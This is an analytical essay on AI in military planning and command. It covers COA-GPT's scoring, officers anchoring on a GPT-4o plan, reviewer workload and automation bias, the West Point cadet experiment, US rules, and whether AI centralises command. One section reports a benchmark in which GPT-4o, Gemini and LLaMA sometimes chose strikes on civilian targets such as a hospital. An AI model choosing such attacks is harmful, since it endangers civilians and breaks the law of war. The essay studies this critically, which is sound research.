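### What counts as a good plan

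All these comparisons depend on how evaluators score a plan, and the Army's experimental planner COA-GPT shows how much the scoring can leave out. The Army Research Laboratory built it around a large language model. The staff describe the mission in text and images, and the system uses military doctrine to propose a course of action, which they can change by giving it feedback. Once they approve a plan, the system runs it in a simulation and scores the result. Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army writes that COA-GPT produces valid plans in seconds, where a staff may need hours or days, and can offer dozens of alternatives, where a staff usually has time for two or three.

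In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) objects to COA-GPT's scoring, which uses three measures: friendly losses, enemy losses and a total score. The total rises by 10 points when the force destroys an enemy unit or takes key terrain, and falls by 10 when a friendly unit retreats or is lost.

Suppose two plans would both take a bridge. The first attacks head-on, destroying twelve enemy units and losing six friendly ones, for a total of 70 points. The second goes around the enemy, destroying three units and losing none, for 40 points. Many commanders would prefer the second plan because it takes the bridge without losses. The separate count of friendly losses would also favour it, but a staff that sorted plans by total score would see the head-on attack first.

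Gallitelli compares this with the Vietnam War, when the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units inflated their counts to please their superiors, and the totals were a poor guide to the enemy's will to keep fighting. In a later study, only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. COA-GPT also leaves out harm to civilians, the effect on public opinion and the difference between losing an ordinary unit and losing a leader. It assumes the planner knows exactly where every unit is, so a plan that does very well in the simulation may fail against an enemy who is hiding.

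The laboratory could fix some of these faults fairly easily, for example by subtracting points for civilian deaths or hiding some enemy units from the planner. Gallitelli accepts that metrics are indispensable for working out how large a force a task needs. His criticism is stronger on morale and the will to fight, which nobody can measure reliably. His evidence for the benefits of AI is weaker than his criticism, since it includes the unsupported claim that 20 soldiers with Maven matched 2,000.

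The same problem affects DASH 3, which didn't test the plans against an enemy who adapts. A "viable and tactically valid" plan is presumably one that a force could carry out with the aircraft, fuel and time it has. That is worth checking, and machines seem to be good at it, but many viable plans still fail in battle.

### Officers who turn to a chatbot

Two American exercises from July 2025 give a closer view of officers working with AI, though without any scores. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame on 18 July at the US Army War College, in a course for officers who serve on theatre-level staffs. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, which the players noticed only 30 minutes into the game. Even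 then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay."

Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the mistake. They blame anchoring, in which a first suggestion pulls later thinking towards it, and automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. A bad plan in DASH 2 mainly wasted the time needed to find it, whereas here the plan also made the officers slower to think of something else.

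The other exercise, on 1 July, asked trainee Army strategists to propose US policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation, so they didn't accept everything it offered. But neither they nor the software brought up Taiwan, and the lead facilitator had to point out the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI, by design, cannot reason about situations without precedent.

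The exercise can't support a conclusion that broad. The students missed Taiwan as well, and the person who noticed had seen other classes make the same omission. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its failure in one exercise is weak evidence of what later models can do. Neither account includes a matching group without AI, so we can't tell whether the officers would have done better alone. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and the War College plans more games to follow it up.

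They advise staff to think about a problem themselves before consulting the software. This is sensible, since people who have already formed a view can compare it with the machine's answer, but it uses up some of the time the software saves. It may also not be enough. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers of the 18 July game had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset, but the players still anchored on Donovan's plan once they had it.

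## Does the human in the team still decide?

The War College players were free to reject Donovan's plan, but for half an hour nobody noticed that it ignored resource limits. An officer can have the formal right to refuse a recommendation but little influence on the outcome, because refusing sensibly takes time and some independent knowledge of the problem. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, sets a higher standard than signed approval. It counts people as meaningfully involved if they can understand, allow, challenge or override the software's output, either when the decision is made or earlier, through authority over how the system works.

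### A minute for each recommendation

Suppose a system makes 600 targeting recommendations an hour, which is fewer than officials claim for Maven, and ten officers review them. Each officer gets 60 an hour, or one a minute. If a proper check takes five minutes, because the officer has to open the original images and look for newer reports about the building, each officer can check 12 of the 60. The officer has to either delay the other 48 or approve them without a check. Checking all 600 properly would take 50 officers.

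*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a fictional officer who has time to read an AI system's 94 per cent confidence score but not to ask about the reasons for the remaining 6 per cent of doubt, such as whether an intercepted signal really comes from the ship in the picture. She authorises the strike and the system logs her approval. The story illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

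If 6 per cent of the 600 recommendations were wrong, there would be 36 errors an hour. Officers who checked a random fifth of the queue and spotted every error in it would catch about seven and approve the other 29. They could catch more by starting with the lowest confidence scores, provided the scores are low when the software is wrong. But a recommendation based on an out-of-date database entry might well get a high score, because nothing else in the data contradicts the entry.

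People who slow down a fast system will also look for ways to get through their decisions more quickly. War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, predicts that they will bundle decisions together, defer too much to the AI and change the system's settings without permission. Bundling is especially easy to imagine. If each approval takes a minute, an officer who approves 20 targets with one click saves 19 minutes without breaking any rule.

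People can lose control over individual cases even when they have time to review them. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases for suspected combatants in Gaza, claimed that reviewers had only seconds for each target. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think those reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If so, people did decide, but they settled a great many cases with one choice of threshold. A commander who lowers the required confidence from 95 to 90 per cent doubles the permitted share of errors without reviewing any individual target.

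### The options on the screen

Even an officer with an hour to decide has to start from what the software presents. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, warns that language models are good at writing fluent justifications, which can make a plan persuasive whether or not it is sound. People also choose differently when the same facts are presented as gains or as losses, as in "nine aircraft in ten should return" and "we expect to lose one aircraft in ten."

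A careful commander can reword a forecast, but it is much harder to notice an option the system never presented. Human staffs have also always shaped their commanders' choices this way. But a commander can learn a staff officer's habits over several years, while a software update may change the system's behavior overnight.

Drinkall calls what is at risk "meaningful human deliberation", the ability to assess and compare machine-made plans critically, with enough time and an awareness of the system's limits. This standard suits a headquarters better than some that campaigners have proposed for autonomous weapons, such as a quick way to abort an attack, because a planning staff can usually stop a plan but has difficulty working out whether it should.

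### Trust that grows with accuracy

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Kahn and colleagues point out that tools which reduce mental effort also encourage people to hand over their judgement. Good performance may make this worse. They cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the more accurate software was also more consistent, but good performance could plausibly have this effect.

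Each of the ten officers properly checks 12 recommendations an hour. If the software is right 90 per cent of the time, an officer finds a mistake about every 50 minutes. If it is right 99 per cent, the officer finds one roughly every eight hours and could easily conclude that checking is a waste of time.

The more accurate software may still be safer. If reviewers catch half the mistakes of the 90 per cent system, five bad recommendations in every hundred get through, compared with one in every hundred if they catch none of the mistakes of the 99 per cent system. Automation bias is therefore a weak reason to use less accurate software, but a better reason for a ministry not to count the reviewer as a second safeguard when it estimates how many errors will reach the battlefield.

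### The West Point experiment

There is little experimental evidence on how military people respond to a machine's advice. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet had to identify a pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of its wings, its wing tips and its tail. The cadets did five practice rounds, then ten real ones in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft were hidden.

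The cadets gave a first answer and then, in most rounds, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. The cadets could then keep or change their answer.

The comparison group came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. Seven were democracies, including the United States, Japan and Sweden. The other two were China and Russia, where the survey reached only city dwellers. Respondents' automation bias varied with their background in AI, in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, where people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. To find people similar to the cadets, the researchers took the 702 respondents who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

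The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice less than half as often as the public, in 3.9 per cent of trials (20 of 516) compared with 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). The trial totals include trials where the advice was correct. In trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and beliefs about AI.

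Cadets also responded to how well the adviser had been tested, as they should have. Across all the rounds, they changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference to them. Neither factor had much effect on how often members of the public changed their answers.

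The study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. But the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so the cadets would have had to reject almost nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, many of them had already given the right answer and kept it. The paper describes an analysis limited to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the results cover 516 trials. That is close to the total of about 524 expected from 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, which suggests that the analysis also included advice that agreed with the first answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept an answer out of confidence in themselves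 rather than distrust of the machine.

The result on wrong advice is more reliable, because it counts only participants who changed a correct answer. But it doesn't prove that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets were all at one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice. The public scored 52 per cent, which is close to guessing when there are only two answers. The statistical adjustment allows for this, but perhaps not completely.

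The 12-minute survey was also very different from work in a wartime headquarters. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets contacted completed it, for a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points. Nobody was tired or in danger, and ten rounds gave the cadets little chance to get used to a reliable system. Nor could the survey test errors of omission, such as ignoring a threat because the software raised no alarm. The results are decent evidence that some groups resist bad advice better than others, but they are little guide to how a colonel would treat a recommendation from software that had already made a thousand correct ones that week.

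### When the crew overruled the machine

Operators can also cause deaths by distrusting a machine that is correct. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

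The crew of the Vincennes had the authority to overrule the machine, and they did. This is a problem for any policy that treats human approval as a safeguard in itself. If the Bloomberg account of the Minab school strike is right, some staff had expected the software to do a check that it didn't do. Telling officers to be more sceptical of the software might have helped at Minab, but it would have been the wrong advice for the crew of the Vincennes.

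Kahn and colleagues conclude that automation bias and algorithm aversion may need separate remedies. Their aversion figures only weakly support this, but both cases suggest that officers need to know when a particular system is reliable. A crew might learn, for example, that its software reads aircraft identification signals well but recognises shapes poorly through cloud.

### What language models choose to strike

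How much harm a hurried reviewer can let through also depends on what the software proposes. Drinkall tested this by benchmarking three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. Each model ran 30 simulations of an air conflict, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

In every simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country each turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the options on the menu were strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets and "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The civilian targets included a hospital and a refugee camp.

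LLaMA struck at least one civilian target in 66.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 16.7 per cent. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation, respectively. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices, and choosing at random would produce about 42 strikes on civilian targets. The models mostly avoided these targets, but even one deliberate attack on civilians is serious because such attacks are illegal.

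Dual-use strikes were much more common, at roughly 15 to 17 per simulation for all three models. These can be lawful if the target makes an effective contribution to military action, destroying it offers a definite military advantage, and the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive relative to that advantage. Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike a casualty score, such as 30 for a railway station or 210 for a hospital, based on deaths in past attacks. The average score rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

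An officer would need only a second to refuse a strike labelled "civilian hospital". The dual-use strikes are harder to review, because a reviewer needs more than a minute to properly weigh a power station's military value against the harm to the people who depend on it. Real targets may also be mislabelled, as the school in Minab reportedly was. If the recommendations become more harmful as a crisis goes on, they may do so just as the staff are getting used to approving them.

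Drinkall acknowledges several limits to the results. Half of the options were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and no human players faced the same choices for comparison. The casualty scores are rough because each averages only three past incidents. The models also acted directly instead of advising an officer, so the benchmark can't show how many of the strikes a reviewer would have stopped. All three models are now old, and none had been adapted for military planning.

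The differences between the models matter more for command than the exact rates. As Drinkall argues, choosing a model also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The officials who buy a model therefore make part of the decision before any commander sees a plan. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon's order to remove Claude could change which options Maven's users see, even if no approval procedure changes.

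### What the rules require

Enthusiasts and sceptics agree that people should control military AI, as an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) observes, but they agree much less on how. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires such systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department also lists duties to use the weapons with appropriate care, follow the law of war and show that the weapons work under realistic conditions. The directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

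This wording leaves plenty of room for people to approve actions without much judgement. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, so it seems to exclude software that only recommends plans or targets. Where it applies, it mainly regulates design. A system with a clear display and a working "reject" button arguably allows human judgement, even if the unit has so few reviewers that nobody has time to exercise it.

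The rule may also be changing. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A week later, before the revision existed, Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would protect people if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. The deadline was in early September, but it is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

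The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems where people initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts could be true, because the chapter is about future systems and the Pentagon was describing present ones.

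In the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress required the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing AI models and to set up senior oversight of advanced AI. The assessments could include a targeting benchmark like Drinkall's, but the requirement doesn't by itself give reviewers more time.

A Senate panel has since approved a fuller definition of "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to provide monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records would help investigators after a bad strike. But panel approval doesn't make the proposal law, and the listed requirements don't guarantee operators a minimum amount of time or cap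 their workload.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. Its best argument is that autonomy is most useful where supervision is hardest, for instance when an enemy has cut communications. Armed forces can use the same argument against a strict minimum, since a weapon that needs human permission is useless when it can't receive it.

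Nearly 60 countries supported the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. It addresses automation bias directly and says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits. The West Point results give some reason to think training could help. However, the declaration is a political commitment that no court or inspector enforces.

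Burak Oktenli, in a 2026 commentary for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that American policy requires human judgement but provides no mechanism for it. A machine that acts unless stopped may finish before its supervisor can intervene. He proposes a control outside the AI system that would hold back a high-stakes action until a person authorises it, and cancel the action if no one does so in time. Low-stakes steps, such as collecting more sensor data, could go ahead without approval.

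Cancelling an action unless a human authorises it would prevent a machine from acting before anyone could stop it, but that default is dangerous when the action is shooting down an incoming missile. It also wouldn't help an officer who has time to read only the confidence score, because the control would let through any strike she authorised.

Protecting the reviewer's judgement would take rules about workload as well as authority. A headquarters could limit how many recommendations each reviewer receives and allow more time for dual-use targets than for a tank in open desert. During exercises, it could also add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they approve most of the errors, the headquarters needs more reviewers or fewer recommendations.

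## Does AI concentrate command at the top?

A headquarters that limits each reviewer's workload still has to decide how senior the reviewers should be. Authority moves down the chain of command if a lieutenant near the front can approve a strike, and up if only a general's staff can. Military writers disagree about whether AI will move authority up or down.

### Two predictions

Armies adopted mission command partly because they had no good alternative. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, traces it to the Prussian reforms of the nineteenth century, when distances and speeds became too great for one general to direct a whole battle. A live digital map removes much of that difficulty. In 1996, Robert Bateman wrote in the magazine *ARMOR* that mission command "will have died with the last non-digital company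 command". On this view, a general who can watch a platoon on a screen and use software to find its best route will sooner or later tell the platoon where to go. Many staff officers in between would have little left to do, since much of their work is passing reports up and turning the general's intentions into orders.

In an essay for CSIS, James Johnson, a strategic studies scholar at the University of Aberdeen, calls generals who direct junior officers' actions "tactical generals". He understands the temptation to do this, because commanders know their own intent best. But junior officers who always have a general directing them won't learn to solve problems alone, which they will need to do when communications fail.

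The opposite prediction is that the same software will give small units the kind of analysis that only a headquarters could once produce. The US Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* illustrates this with a scene in which an AI interprets heat signatures and supply patterns as a possible artillery staging point. A fighter named Shevchenko requests a strike through Ukraine's DELTA system while headquarters analysts are still assessing the wider situation.

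The enemy may also force armies to decentralise. Jamming cuts units off from their superiors, and large headquarters make good targets. One US Army general called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts", according to Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024). RAND, an American research organisation, considers the US Air Force's centralised air operations centres a significant vulnerability.

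Jamming is a stronger argument for mission command than the danger to headquarters. A unit that can't receive orders has to act without them, but a general whose headquarters is in danger can spread the staff and computers across many cellars and still make every decision. Even Shevchenko has to request the strike, so presumably someone else has to approve it.

Smaller staffs could fit either prediction, because a small staff could be one of hundreds, each running its own fight, or the only one left. A study on the website The Republic of Agora (2025) scored several designs for an AI-assisted staff, including on how well they withstood Chinese attempts to disrupt them. Small staffs that learned from feedback produced more viable options than large traditional ones, and did so faster. According to the study, however, decentralised AI agents can pull a force in different directions if they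 lack a common command logic.

A change in the rank of the person who approves a typical strike after a force gets the software would be better evidence than the number of Maven accounts, because having an account lets someone see the map but doesn't show whether they may act on it. If generals were taking control, that rank would rise, orders would become longer and more specific, and units would stop to ask permission more often even when their links worked. If mission command were getting stronger, orders would get shorter and mostly state intent, and a battalion that lost its connection during an exercise would carry on about as well as before.

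There is a little evidence for the first pattern. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, the French Army has found that centralising digital tools and bureaucratic complexity can "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative", though those tools weren't necessarily AI. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a preliminary assessment by Burdette and colleagues at RAND (2026), advises the US military to look for uses of AI that take advantage of mission command, but armies may not follow that advice.

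### Cheaper predictions and the value of judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make the best-known argument that AI will spread decisions through the ranks. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a truck in a blurred picture carries a missile. Judgment means specifying how good or bad each outcome would be. As machines make prediction easier, good data and human judgment should become more valuable, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper.

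Suppose a model estimates a probability p that the truck carries a missile, and that it otherwise carries civilians. If destroying the missile is worth B and killing the civilians costs C, a strike is worthwhile on average when

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C)

A commander who considers the civilian deaths nine times as bad as destroying the missile is good should therefore strike only if p is above 90 per cent. A better model would give a better estimate of p, but it couldn't determine how C compares with B. A force that receives a thousand such estimates a day instead of ten has to make that comparison a hundred times as often.

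Whether command becomes more centralised depends on who makes the comparison. If the same values apply everywhere, a general can set the 90 per cent threshold once and let machines apply it to every truck. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that this would strengthen the incentive to concentrate decisions at the top. But if the values depend on the village, the week and the state of the ceasefire talks, someone who knows the situation has to judge each case. Goldfarb and Lindsay think war is mostly like this second case, so they expect junior personnel to need more political understanding, as well as enough technical skill to repair the software.

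They sort military tasks by how much data is available and how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teams (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

Goldfarb and Lindsay see drawbacks in spreading judgment more widely. When everyone shares responsibility, no one is clearly accountable, and more people can block a decision. Enemies will also try to make the judgments harder, for instance by feeding the models false data or presenting morally awkward targets. As a result, wars with AI could last longer and be less decisive.

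Goldfarb helped to identify an important exception to their economic rule. In a paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find that prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult. In complex environments, much also depends on whether better prediction allows people to automate the decision. Judgment in war is notoriously difficult, so the rule may fail in the cases that matter most here. A staff that can't weigh the civilian harm in a thousand separate cases might adopt one threshold for all of them, which would return the decision to the general.

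### Small decisions with political effects

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that letting AI handle tactical tasks while people handle strategy won't confine its effects to tactics. He starts from Boyd's later sketch of the loop, in which orientation shapes what people observe, decide and do. He argues that software trained on past data lacks the human understanding that orientation requires, so people can't rely on it in a new situation. Tactical decisions also have strategic effects because force and politics affect each other, so a bad decision about one building can alter a war even if people make all the strategic decisions.

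The strike on the school in Minab shows that hitting one target can have large political effects, whatever part AI played in it. Johnson doubts that armies can keep machine prediction separate from human judgment. People under stress tend to defer to machines, and rival states push each other to decide faster.

He recommends preserving mission command, but some of his own evidence counts against it. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex organisations. Complexity favours local control, while tight coupling, in which one failure quickly sets off others, favours a swift central response. Perrow thought that giving lower levels more authority would not work well in systems with both features, because people at those levels can't foresee failures elsewhere. If AI ties thousands of units closely together, a captain may understand the local fight perfectly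 and still cause trouble for a unit 200 kilometres away.

### An argument from logic

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, go further than Johnson. They argue that more data or computing power can't overcome AI's limited usefulness in command, whether tactical or strategic. Machine learning relies on induction, which extends patterns from past cases to new ones. In their view, induction can't replace the abduction that war requires, which means reasoning from a few facts to the best explanation for them.

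Suppose an enemy brigade's radios fall silent. If attacks followed eight of the last ten such silences, a simple inductive estimate gives an 80 per cent chance of attack. But a commander who has just heard that the brigade's signals officer defected might guess that the enemy is changing its codes, an explanation nobody could find by counting past silences.

Hunter and Bowen consider undecidability the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly. They cite a proof that Magic: The Gathering, a card game with far stricter rules than war, is complex enough to represent any computation, so no program can work out the winner from every possible position.

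Undecidability is a weak reason to prefer human commanders, because no general can solve an undecidable problem in every case either. Generals don't need to, since an army can win with a plan that is good enough against a particular enemy at a particular time. A machine could be useful if it found such plans more often than people do.

### What better models change

The claim about abduction has held up worst. Learning by induction doesn't limit a model to inductive answers. A language model that has learned from medical diagnoses, detective stories and military histories can suggest several reasons for the brigade's silence, including a change of codes, and propose ways to tell them apart. Models in 2026 do this routinely, but it is less clear how well they do it when an enemy is planting the evidence. DASH 3 didn't test this, because people had verified the tools' data in advance.

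Hunter and Bowen make a stronger argument when they cite a person's victory over a strong Go program in 2023. Software can beat almost everyone and still have a weakness that an opponent finds by searching for it. Better models may have fewer such weaknesses, but an enemy in war has good reason to keep looking for them.

Johnson's description of AI as static and cut off from its surroundings fits the systems of 2022 better than models that can read the day's reports and discuss an enemy's politics. His point about nuclear crises is stronger, because there is very little data on how nuclear-armed states behave on the brink of war, and AI would have to learn largely from simulations. But human leaders have little experience of such crises either, so the lack of data is a reason for caution about anyone's predictions. Small decisions can also have political effects however good the software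 is.

Goldfarb and Lindsay treated AI mainly as a way to make predictions, but language models now also produce something that looks like judgment. Claude reportedly ranks Maven's targets by strategic importance, which depends on a view of what matters. Even if a future model imitated a commander's priorities very closely, someone would still have to decide whose priorities it should follow, and greater accuracy wouldn't give the model the authority to choose. That part of their argument therefore applies to newer systems too.

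### Centaurs and minotaurs

The defence analyst Paul Scharre calls a team in which people direct machines a "centaur", after the creature with a human head and a horse's body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect many military teams to resemble minotaurs instead, which have a bull's head on a human body. In these teams, an AI sets the goals and people do the physical work.

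Their main reason is that AI has advanced faster than robotics. Software can already identify and rank an artillery battery's targets, but people still have to drag the guns through mud, load them and repair them. Amazon's warehouses already divide work this way. The software assigns goods to whatever locations will save time, so workers couldn't find an item without its instructions.

They also think soldiers will gradually come to treat a machine's advice as an order. A soldier who overrules a reliable system with access to many sensors may endanger the rest of the squad. Faster battles leave less time to object, and an AI that tracks everyone's position could prevent soldiers from shooting their own side. If minotaurs win more battles, armies that refuse to use them will be at a disadvantage.

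The warehouse comparison is weaker than the artillery example, because Amazon designs its buildings around the software and they don't come under fire. Deference isn't automatic either, since the West Point cadets rarely followed bad advice. Minotaurs have an advantage only while robotics lags behind AI, because better robots could replace the human body as well. Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that machines already face fewer physical difficulties in the air.

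Their argument about speed is harder to dismiss. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre himself describes a possible "singularity" in warfare, in which AI changes tactics so much that people can't keep up. The human commanding a human-machine team would then slow it down.

Whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur also depends on how much of the force is counted as the team. A squad that takes orders from software is a minotaur, but if a human general sets the software's goals, the force as a whole is a centaur. Such a force would be extremely centralised, because the general's wishes could reach every soldier without passing through another officer's judgment.

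The most extreme case is an AI general. Sparrow and Henschke say this isn't feasible yet, because simulations don't represent weapons, units, terrain and local people accurately enough for an AI to learn real command from them. They expect better simulations to make it possible.

### China's AI commander

Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentized" warfare for a coming stage in which AI is as central to fighting as engines and computer networks were in earlier ones. According to Johnson, authors in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, predict that AI will automate the OODA loop for commanding autonomous weapons, and that machines will increasingly replace human observation, judgment, prediction and action. They also stress training and the human-machine interface, so they evidently still expect people to take part.

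In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had built an AI commander, which took the top role in computer wargames. They modelled it on human commanders, including their flaws, and kept it in the laboratory. This shows that Chinese researchers want to study machine command, but not that the PLA is willing to let software command troops or that this software would do it well.

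Other Chinese experts have doubts about the PLA's data and networks, and about whether it could trust AI systems. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found these concerns in a 2024 study of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. More recently, some Chinese military thinkers have argued for greater flexibility and local initiative with the help of new technology, according to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*.

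China's PLA has traditionally had centralised command, and software that carries orders directly to every unit might appeal to a party that wants firm control of its army. But the party would then have to trust the software and the engineers who maintain it. Delegating decisions to officers under mission command has risks too. RAND researchers warn that it could make PLA units more aggressive and less coordinated in a crisis.

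Western writers often suggest that their armies will use AI better because they are used to delegating. This may be true, but it is also what the writers would like to believe, and the French army, itself a Western army, has complained about software that centralises command.

### From a shared platform to a machine commander

A shared platform such as Maven would become a machine commander only if a government let it issue orders that officers must obey. The government would also have to let it move troops, fuel and ammunition from one commander to another without asking either, change the plan during a battle, and accept losses up to some limit.

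Following earlier research, Goldfarb and Lindsay divide command into defining the mission, managing operations and motivating people. Management would be the easiest part to hand over to software, and an army could do it gradually. A commander might start with rules like NATO's for changing supply bases, approving the conditions in advance and letting software give the order once it detects them. The commander might then do the same for withdrawals and later for attacks. Eventually, officers might have approved every rule but decided little about any particular battle.

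Civilian leaders could still set an AI general's war aims, as Sparrow and Henschke presume they would. But an instruction to hold a port with few losses leaves the machine to decide how many lives the port is worth. A government could specify a number, but it would probably want to change it as the war went on. Motivating soldiers would be even harder to delegate. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that soldiers use their initiative well when leaders help them understand why they are fighting.

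Political leaders would gain the most power, because they could direct a whole force without generals who might delay, object or resign. This would also make it easier for whoever controlled the system to misuse it. Soldiers might gain if the system won battles with fewer casualties. Sparrow and Henschke worry that it might instead sacrifice human lives to clear the way for a more valuable robot, though a good record in battle would partly ease that concern.

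Soldiers would also lose a superior who could listen to their reasons and would have to answer for their deaths. Sparrow and Henschke reply that human generals have arbitrary power over their troops too, and they expect the law to hold someone further up the chain responsible for the machine's decisions. That person might have had little to do with the order. Civilians in the war zone would also lose some protection, because fewer officers could refuse an unlawful attack.

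Senior officers would lose more authority to a machine commander than anyone else, and they have a large say in writing doctrine and choosing software, so they are unlikely to appoint one in a single decision. A machine commander is more likely to emerge from many small delegations, each of which saves a busy headquarters some time.

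## Do human-machine teams strengthen deterrence or make crises more dangerous?

A headquarters can respond faster by handing work to software, and a government that expects a quick, effective defence may decide not to attack. But if both sides in a crisis rely on that speed, neither may have time to find out that the other didn't mean to start a war.

### Persuading an attacker that it will fail

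Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by changing what it expects to happen if it does. In deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens to seriously harm the attacker afterwards, for instance by bombing its cities. In deterrence by denial, the defender convinces the attacker that the attack itself will fail or cause it unacceptable losses.

Human-machine teams mostly affect denial. A government that weighed only gains and losses would attack if

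pV > C

where p is its estimate of the chance of success, V is the value of what it hopes to win and C is the expected cost. If it values an island at 100, thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of taking it and expects to pay 40, attacking looks worth 20. A defender that brings the chance down to 40 per cent and the cost up to 50 turns that into a loss of 10. These are the attacker's own estimates, so a defence it has never heard of won't deter it.

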